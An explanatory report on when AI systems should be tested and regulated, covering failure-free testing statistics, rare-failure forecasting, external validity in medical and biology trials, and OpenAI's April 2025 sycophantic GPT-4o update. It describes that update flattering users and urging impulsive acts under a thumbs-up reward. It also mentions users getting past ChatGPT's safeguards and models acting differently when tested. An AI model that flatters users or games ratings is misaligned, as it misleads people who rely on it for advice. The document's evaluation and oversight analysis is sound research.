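# Evaluating AI before and after deployment, and where regulation should begin

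## What deployment means and why regulation turns on it

Anyone who writes rules for artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide when those rules begin to apply. A rule can begin when a company trains a system, tests it, first lets its own staff use it, gives a few outside customers access, or releases it to the general public. Deployment usually means making an AI model or system available for real use, and many laws depend on whether it has happened. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace this approach to the regulation of ordinary products, which assumes that a firm builds a product and then sells it, that the danger comes from customers using it, and that the firm's duties therefore start when the product reaches the market.

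A kettle fits those assumptions well, but a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task, fits them less well because its makers may use it heavily before they sell it and keep changing it afterwards. The word "deployment" also has no settled meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, applies it to use inside the developer's own company as well as to use by customers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) starts from the release of a system and then discusses "internal deployment" as a variant. EU law uses the terms "placing on the market" and "putting into service". A company whose staff used a system every day could truthfully say that, under one of these definitions, it had not deployed the system.

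### One model from training to download

Suppose a company sets out to build a general-purpose model and names it Larch. Its engineers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from an enormous body of text and images over weeks or months. Larch answers nobody's questions yet, so its output can hurt nobody. (People whose personal data went into the training set may already have a complaint, and a thief could steal the unfinished model.)

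Evidence is scarce before training because there is no model to test, but the company knows roughly how much computation the training will take. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats this as an advantage for regulators, because precautions such as stronger cybersecurity can begin on the first day of training. But the amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), rules based on training computation assume that a model gains its abilities during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that more of the recent gains have come from later refinement and from letting models compute for longer when they are used.

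After pre-training, the engineers refine Larch for particular purposes, alternating between adjustments and tests until the results satisfy them. Pre-deployment evaluation begins at this stage. Testers give Larch standard sets of questions and try to provoke it into harmful answers. Few people besides the testers are exposed to the model, unless a test connects it to real computer systems. These tests provide the first direct evidence of what Larch can do, but only under conditions the testers thought to set up.

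The staff then start using Larch to write the company's software, read its confidential files and help design its successor. Such internal deployment often has fewer safeguards than customers would get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which developers build to comply with any request. The company is now at risk, and so are the people whose data it holds. Real use also produces evidence, in logs and staff complaints, but it stays inside the company, where no customer, journalist or outside researcher can see it.

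The company next makes a limited release to forty firms, including a hospital group and a recruitment agency, which connect their own software to Larch over the internet. Patients and job applicants are now exposed to Larch, and few of them will know it. The company learns how Larch performs on work that its engineers did not invent, but it chose these firms, and they may well be more careful than the next forty thousand to use it.

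Once a model is released to the public, anyone can use it, and evidence about it becomes plentiful but scattered. In *Safe beyond sale*, an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop (2024) group the people who hold this evidence by their place in the chain from the model's host to the people it affects. Hosts, the companies that run the model on their computers, can tell which businesses have built it into their products. The providers of those products can see how people use them, and users see the answers. Affected people, such as a job applicant rejected by a recruiter's software, may not know that AI was involved. Post-deployment monitoring means collecting evidence from all these groups while the system is in use.

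Finally, the company publishes Larch's weights, the numbers set during training that hold what the model has learned. Anyone can now download Larch and run it privately. Wider exposure gave the company more evidence at every earlier stage, but now the company can see less of how Larch is used, because the copies run on machines it cannot observe.

### The model and the system around it

The hospital group in this story uses a product with Larch inside, and much of the argument about when regulation should begin depends on whether a rule covers the product or Larch itself. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents for definitions and found that many of them blur the boundary between model and system. They propose defining a model as trained parameters (the weights) together with the architecture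 needed to compute with them. A system is one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and whatever configuration joins the parts. Under these definitions, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

So the hospital's standing instructions to Larch and the database of treatment guidelines Larch uses are both part of the system. A filter that blocks dangerous answers is harder to classify, because some filters are simple rules and others are themselves trained.

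The distinction matters because a test result holds only for the system tested. Larch might refuse a request when it runs alone but comply when a provider's instructions encourage it to. Sun and colleagues give the example of AlienChat, a Chinese application whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, reasoning that components they had added elicited the material. Such a failure can appear only once an application exists, whereas dangerous knowledge in a model's weights is present beforehand and may surface in any application built on the model.

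A rule about models can therefore apply earlier than a rule about systems, which can't apply until someone has assembled a system. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe the choice between regulating models and regulating their uses as the key debate in policy on the most capable AI. They propose regulating the large developers instead. A duty on a company can apply continuously, without a launch to trigger it.

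### When a duty applies, and when someone checks it

In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) distinguish between when a duty binds a company ("rule timing") and when anyone gathers evidence that the company has met it ("scrutiny timing"). They divide an algorithm's life into the periods before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. A rule can target any of these periods, and a regulator can check compliance in the same period or a later one.

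The running example is a lender that trains an algorithm to approve loans. A ban on using certain personal characteristics targets the stage before training. An official could enforce it through a licence before work starts, an inspection of the finished algorithm, or an audit years later, when rejected applicants complain. Some combinations of target and enforcement time are impossible. For example, no one can check a rule about actual results, such as how the loans turn out for different groups, until there are loans.

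Gillis and colleagues see particular promise in the middle period. A human loan officer's judgement is hard to write down in advance, but a trained algorithm is a mathematical object that officials can examine before it decides any cases. A regulator who judges the lender only by results may punish bad luck, because borrowers can default when the economy weakens. That risk is smaller when the training data closely resemble later applicants, because the results are then more likely to reflect the lender's own decisions. Early inspection is also easier to justify for an algorithm with one job than for Larch, whose future tasks nobody can list.

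The phrase "regulate before deployment" can mean that the law should already bind the company by then, that testing should be complete, or that someone other than the company should have done the testing. These requirements don't always go together. A law could bind Larch's developer from the start of training but leave most of the testing until hospitals are using the system. Another could apply only at public release but still require records of tests from months before. Either law could let the company's own staff do the testing.

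Who tests an AI system depends partly on when it is tested, because different testers have different access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the access each type of auditor has. Internal teams can examine the training data and the workings of the model. Trusted outside auditors usually get part of that access, and regulators get part or all of it. Independent researchers and ordinary users can typically only send inputs and look at the outputs. Before release, independent researchers can't test the system unless the company gives them access or the law requires it. After release, thousands of people can test the product, though they can see very little of its inner workings.

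### The case for acting early and the case for waiting

One simple position is that developers and regulators must find the dangers before anyone is exposed to them. The strongest argument for it is that some harms cannot be undone. Compensation does not bring back the dead, and a court cannot erase what has already influenced voters in an election. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) add in *Mapping AI Policy* that some harms, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, happen too fast for any response. They also point out that developers are the first to bear the cost of early rules and typically pass it on to customers, whereas the harm from late rules falls first on victims, who must then find the money and patience to seek redress. Many people with small or scattered injuries never do.

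The opposing view is that the dangers depend on users and settings that exist only after release. Stein and Dunlop argue that nobody can reliably anticipate many of the harms, such as those from two AI systems interacting, before a model is in use. Testing Larch's knowledge of chemistry will not show what happens when half the recruiters in a city rely on it. Regulators who write rules early also have to guess at future harms, and because the technology has so many uses, those rules may restrict much that is harmless. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a model uses the same ability to write a fraudulent email as to write honest advertising.

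Both sides can cite the same events. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* notes that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its launch, despite thorough testing beforehand. CFG sees this as a reason to be stricter before launch. Someone on the other side could fairly reply that the testing had already been done and that users found what it missed.

Much of the disagreement is about which harms to worry about. If a capability is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, evaluators checking early know what to look for. If the harm depends on context, the people closest to the use are better placed to see it. Curl and Rozenshtein think that harms wholly independent of context are rare, which is a reason not to rely on early rules alone, except where the rare harm would be very large and permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the resulting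 "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too soon may choose useless or harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

### Why "before" and "after" blur

Both positions assume a single moment of release, but often there isn't one. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual release, use on the developer's own platform, access through an API, downloadable files, and fully open. A developer can stop at any level or move between levels over time.

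Developers can manage this movement through staged release. They give a small group access, watch for problems, and widen access if few appear. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) explains that this is attractive because the developer can repair or withdraw every copy with little disruption while the model runs only on hosted computers and serves a few chosen firms. At each stage, the same model is deployed for the people it already reaches, such as the hospital's patients, and still being tested for the general public.

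Updates cause a different problem. Larch's developer will retrain it, connect it to new databases and perhaps let it send emails. Other firms will train it further for their own purposes, and CFG warns that this can bring out dangerous abilities in a model whose original version passed its safety evaluation. Ziosi and colleagues observe that such reuse also makes it hard to distinguish producers from users. Testing would never end if every change counted as a new release, but if none did, last year's approval would cover a product that no longer exists. A regulator therefore has to say how much change is enough to start the process again.

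Releasing a model's weights restores a sharp line between before and after deployment, though only for the original developer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone on the internet can download, and adds that people can then use and modify it without restriction. Websites that host the files can take them down, which will stop some casual misusers, but copies remain elsewhere and nobody can force their owners to install a fix. Monitoring may still reveal harm after release, but the developer cannot recall the model.

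A cautious developer can offer Larch as a hosted service first and publish the weights later if nothing alarming happens. This is sensible but not sufficient. Once the weights are public, anyone with some computing power and a little skill can try to retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which customers of an ordinary hosted service cannot do. Months of uneventful hosted use therefore provide little evidence of how altered copies will behave, so the developer has to make and test such alterations itself before it publishes the weights.

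## How much failure-free testing can prove

Before launch, Larch's developer runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no faults. This is good news, but a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations would have had about a 90% chance of not appearing in the test. If a few assumptions hold, the developer can calculate how much the clean result does establish. Statisticians call the shorthand version of this calculation the rule of three.

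### The rule of three

Let p be the unknown chance that a single conversation goes wrong. The chance that it goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean run would be very unlikely, so a tester who has seen one can reject large values of p. The usual convention is to reject every value that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

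(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

For 10,000 clean conversations, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If people hold 100 million conversations a day with Larch, there could be up to 30,000 failures a day within that bound. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the developer can't tell from this test. To bring the bound below one failure a day, or 1 in 100 million conversations, the developer would need about 300 million clean conversations, as many as Larch's users hold in three days.

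Whether 30,000 failures a day is tolerable depends on what counts as a failure, since clumsy translations and usable recipes for a nerve agent can occur at the same rate.

The most important assumption is that the testers draw their conversations from the same distribution as real use. Ten thousand polite questions in English put no bound on the failure rate among teenagers writing in Finnish, and tests often differ from real use in less obvious ways. The tests must also be independent, so asking 100 questions 100 times each does not count as 10,000 tests. The model must stay the same, and the graders must recognise every failure. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000.

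### Driverless cars and aircraft software

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, a distance found by dividing 3 by the human rate. They calculated that this would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles in the six years to 2015.

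Testing takes the fewest miles when the record is perfect. Real cars will eventually kill someone, and estimating their death rate to within 20% would require counting 96 deaths over roughly 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to compare injury rates. Test driving can therefore settle questions about common harms, but the rarer the harm and the better the car, the longer testing takes.

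Engineers of aircraft software had faced this problem long before. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a program allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, failures would be ten billion hours apart on average, so testers would wait about 1.14 million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

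Testing language models avoids part of this difficulty, because the models are easy to copy and a test conversation can take seconds. Butler and Finelli allowed for a similar exception. If a system handles only one input a month in service, and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing can be done in 16 days. But they warned that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. Larch's developer could generate 300 million test conversations far more easily than anyone could read them.

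In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to its running for a further t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the odds of another 1,000 are even, and the observer can be 95% sure of only about the next 53. To have even odds on a billion hours, the observer must see the program run for a billion hours without failing or start with a strong belief that it is good.

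Such a belief needs its own evidence, and a developer's good record provides less than one might hope. If all n of the developer's earlier products met the standard, Littlewood and Strigini estimate a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too. After nine successes out of nine, the tenth product would still have a 1-in-11 chance of falling short.

Repairs make reliability even harder to prove by testing. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time as engineers removed faults, but the total testing behind each estimate rose faster, from 22 times that average to 70 times. The engineers had found the frequent faults first. The remaining ones took longer to appear, and fixing them improved reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and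 Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time. Larch has the same problem because its developer retrains it regularly. Strictly, each update resets the count of clean conversations to zero, unless the developer can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

One critic called Kalra and Paddock's assumptions simplistic. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list, describing their argument as straightforward classical inference that assumes the system and its use do not change. If anything, that assumption favours the tester, since a changing car on changing roads would be harder to vouch for. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software,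 while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

### What 271 million miles on the road added

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. They drove those miles while operating as a taxi service in five urban areas. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, or 82% fewer. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% rarer.

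These differences are large, and the events are common enough to count, so the comparison answers the question about injuries well. But Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. The 275 million miles were a minimum, which assumed a fleet that kills nobody and never changes. Waymo combines the miles of successive software versions because, it says, splitting them would leave too little data for each. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

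A company's analysis of its own product needs an independent check, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) provided one in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS removed duplicate and trivial reports from the federal crash records and kept only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

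No affordable test programme would have produced this evidence, so supporters of early release can fairly say that waiting for it would have meant waiting for ever. But driving those miles would have revealed a bad car only by letting it hurt people. Human drivers would have had about 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, and a fleet twice as dangerous would have had about 2,000, unless the company or the officials who issue permits had stopped it early. Before launch, Waymo relies instead on a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the system is acceptably safe, and it treats the crash statistics as a later check on that argument.

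### Right once and right every time

Measuring safety by crash rate assumes that one mile is much like another. The same assumption about inputs is a poor approximation for language models, because their failures cluster on particular inputs. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same task that differ in details such as names or layout.

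The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four versions in a family correctly on all four tries, for sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%. Small differences between models also became large, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

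Part of this drop is expected, because a model is more likely to fail at least once in sixteen chances than in one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, its single-try score of 97.8% would imply a perfect family only about 70% of the time, but the actual figure was 92.4%. Its errors are mostly on a few questions that it gets wrong repeatedly. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions a model failed on every try and half to questions it sometimes got right.

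In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. It drew 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three versions combined drew only 11. A tester who picked one of those three would have seen almost no errors, and repeating it would not have revealed the problem.

These scores are not error rates for everyday use, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one model from an earlier panel had failed it. Individual volunteers working without tools answered 90.8% of the original versions correctly. That is below the best models' single-try scores, but nobody tested the volunteers on repeated tries.

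### Forecasting failures from near misses

If some inputs are much riskier than others, a tester can learn not only whether each one passed but also how likely it was to fail. A question that Larch refused to answer may have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful answer, or a one-in-a-billion chance, and the rule of three counts both simply as passes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test.

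Researchers first sample queries from the distribution they expect in use and define the behaviour they are worried about. For each query they measure an "elicitation probability", the chance that a fresh answer will show the behaviour. They can do this by repeating the query hundreds of times. They can also use less computation by picking one specific harmful answer and calculating from the model's word probabilities how likely the model is to produce it.

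Most of the danger usually comes from the few riskiest queries, so the method needs only those. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, implies that under fairly general conditions the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release.

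Suppose that Larch's developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth riskiest has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). Moving from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% therefore cuts the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold step cuts it by another third. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest query tested.

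The same line gives an estimate of the total risk, the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment shows the behaviour. This can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce it. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1-in-100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, made predictions from small subsets, and compared them with the rest. When they predicted the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. In a broader set of comparisons, some of which started from only 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large. Underestimates are the greater worry for a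 developer. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

A rough forecast of the worst case is much more useful for a release decision than the rule of three, even if a factor of ten is a wide margin of error by engineering standards. After a test of 900 queries with no failures, the developer could have used the rule only to conclude that a failure rate as high as 1 in 300 was still plausible.

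The method depends on conditions that may not hold in a real launch. Jones and colleagues drew test and "deployment" queries from the same source, so their results don't show what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt to the model. A small test may not reach the range where the trend becomes a straight line, and chance can tilt a line fitted to only ten points. Their largest extrapolations covered a factor of 1,000. To stay within that range for 100 million conversations a day, Larch's developer would need about 100,000 test queries. Above all, the method can forecast only failures that someone has defined in advance.

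### Search, proof and safety margins

Every calculation so far treats testing as sampling. Some engineers object that they know better ways to establish safety, and they have a good case for certain risks.

Instead of sampling at random, testers can search for failures deliberately. An attacker who wants weapons instructions from Larch will keep trying until something works, so for this kind of misuse, whether a successful attack exists matters more than how often ordinary users stumble on it. Testers can optimise the wording of a prompt or retrain a copy of the model to bring out the behaviour. A single success disproves a claim of safety that millions of random conversations might not have disproved. A failed search is harder to interpret because, as Jones and colleagues point out, it may have covered the wrong kind of attack or stopped before it reached the best one. They also note that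 a successful search may find failures too rare to matter in use.

Search also helps with accidents whose causes people already know. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in each driver's place in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This focuses testing on situations where people die, without 275 million miles of uneventful driving in between. But the method can only replay crashes that human drivers have had, and a driverless car may crash in new ways.

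Formal proof can establish more than testing because it shows mathematically that a program has some property for every input. It suits risks that can be stated exactly. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of proving that a system produces a certain output only when two of its modules agree. Similarly, a developer might prove that the software around Larch never sends an email without a person's approval. Nobody can yet prove that Larch's medical advice is sound, since no one has a formal definition of sound advice. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. For example, the proof about emails would still hold if the person approving them had stopped reading them.

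Physical engineering traditionally relies on safety margins. A bridge that holds twice its expected load will also hold the expected load. Littlewood and Strigini object that this reasoning needs a measurable stress and a system that responds to it smoothly, and that software usually offers neither. Fifteen models failed one version of the spatial question and hardly any failed the other three, which suggests that language models are no smoother. Margins make more sense for limits outside the model, such as a cap on the payments it can make in a day. They may also work for dangerous abilities. If experts with every advantage cannot get a model to help them build a weapon, a novice probably can't either.

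A developer could instead combine safeguards, but their failure rates can be multiplied only if they fail independently. Suppose Larch fails once in 10,000 conversations, and a second model that checks its answers misses one failure in 10,000. If those failures were independent, only 1 in 100 million conversations would contain a failure that got through, a rate that would otherwise take 300 million clean tests to establish. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. They found that the combined programs were more reliable than single ones, but much less so than independence would imply, partly because an input that is hard for one program tends to be hard for the others. Kelly and colleagues found the same tendency in models from competing companies. Two or more models failed in 122 of the study's question families, and in 83 of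 those a single version of the question accounted for at least half of the wrong answers.

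## Whether test results carry over to real use

Statistics from clean test runs apply to real use only if the test resembles real use. External validity is the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. Suppose Larch answers 95% of a set of medical questions correctly. The hospital group wants to know how Larch will perform on a ward at night, and the score helps predict that only to the extent that the ward resembles the test.

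Real inputs may be messier than test inputs. People may leave out something important, misread the answer or ignore it. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

### Eye clinics and hospital wards

Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and can blind people with diabetes. Google built a system that detects it in photographs of the back of the eye, and the system was about as accurate as specialists on stored photographs. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics in Thailand as the system was introduced there, and reported their findings in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*.

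In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs (21%) as too poor to grade. Nurses often had to take photographs in rooms they could not darken. Under the study's rules, a patient with an ungradable photograph had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse saw nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. The earlier accuracy figure covered only photographs good enough to grade, so these problems do not contradict it.

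Later results were better. Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for specialists reading the same images. This suggests that the earlier problems came more from conditions in the clinics than from the model's ability to read a good photograph.

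A second case is a model meant to give American hospitals early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, sold the model, which scored each patient's risk, and reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a figure of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert level studied, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

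Timing may be part of the explanation. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that the Epic model scored 0.87 on predictions from a patient's whole stay, but 0.62 on predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Once a doctor has ordered blood tests and antibiotics, the records reflect the doctor's suspicion, and a model can score well by detecting that suspicion too late to help. Epic revised the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

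Epic's advice in effect abandons the idea of one test for all hospitals. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of them Google employees, warn that real health questions often differ dramatically from academic test sets. They suggest clinical pilots, staged rollouts or shadow trials before a wide release. In a shadow trial, the system runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. Such a trial would have exposed the drop in Michigan at little risk to patients. In Thailand, it would have shown how many photographs were rejected, but not the journeys those rejections caused.

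### People between the model and the result

A chatbot for the public can also fail because the patient has to describe the problem and then decide what to do with the answer. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial of this by Bean and colleagues. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. The researchers asked 1,298 members of the public to work out what was wrong and what to do about it. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any other method they liked, usually a search engine.

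*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that models working alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the models alone chose the right course of action a little over 56% of the time, and people using them about 44%. The control group named the right condition more than 40% of the time, more often than the chatbot users. The chatbot users also did no better than the control group at deciding what to do next, which is the more important question.

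In the conversations, people did not know which details mattered and gave them out slowly. The models mixed good advice with bad, and small changes in wording could reverse the advice. Two participants described symptoms of the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. One wrote of suddenly developing the worst headache ever, and the model correctly advised urgent care. The other called it a terrible headache, and the model suggested it was a migraine and advised rest in a dark room.

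The models date from late 2024 and are now old. A newer model might help more by asking better questions. Better medical knowledge would not have helped much, because the models already scored 95% on the study's own measure of it. The participants were also acting out a script, and a person with a real headache may describe it differently, so the trial is closer to real use but still differs from it.

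An artificial test can make a system look worse than it is, as well as better. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health recommended a consultation within 24 to 48 hours, instead of a visit to an emergency department, for more than half of true emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examines this kind of result by comparing structured case summaries with messages in a patient's own style, and attributes part of the failure to how testers presented the cases.

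The same gap affects estimates of danger. Language models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory biology, raising fears that they could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the internet, and the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who judged the samples did not know who had used a model.

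Four of the 77 people who could use models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who could not (6.6%). People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, those with models became less confident in them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The model group got further on average, and more people in it than in the other group completed each step, for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that just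 missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

In both trials, the model's score when tested alone overstated what people could do with it, whether the outcome was a correct diagnosis or a step towards a weapon. Hong and colleagues say the biology result may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case, since newer models make fewer errors and users will become more skilled. On the other hand, the participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a real amateur would find hard to get.

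Andrew Bean's colleague Adam Mahdi argues that AI systems for health should go through trials with varied, real users, as new medicines do. But companies release new models faster than such trials can be finished. Two came out while Hong's participants were still working in the lab, and when both trials appeared in February 2026, the models they had tested were no longer the newest. Repeating such a trial for every update would delay each update by months.

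### The update that users liked

Testing with real users offers no protection if the test measures the wrong thing about them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how this happened. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

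Before the launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers, however, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the release process had no test for it, and nobody had told the expert testers to look for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' unease, which nobody could quantify, and launched the model.

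The A/B test used real people with their own questions, so its inputs were very realistic. But it measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery, so the results helped the sycophantic update pass review. OpenAI believes that the training had a similar flaw. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this probably weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

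After the withdrawal, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early-access phase for users willing to give direct feedback, and promised to explain known limitations when announcing updates, even small ones.

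The expert testers' warning came before release, and a stricter process would have acted on it. But two days of wide use confirmed a problem that OpenAI's tests had not. Those two days put many people at risk, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and the company conceded that many had come to rely on it for deeply personal advice. The fault was also obvious enough for users to notice at once. A milder fault that made people slightly more dependent on the model over a year might have escaped both the tests and a weekend of monitoring.

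In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) are mainly concerned with slow effects of that kind. They separate first-order effects, meaning what a system immediately produces, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using it. A benchmark, or standard set of questions, can measure how often an AI assistant answers accurately, but not whether the assistant improves the quality of people's work, because that depends on what they do with the answers.

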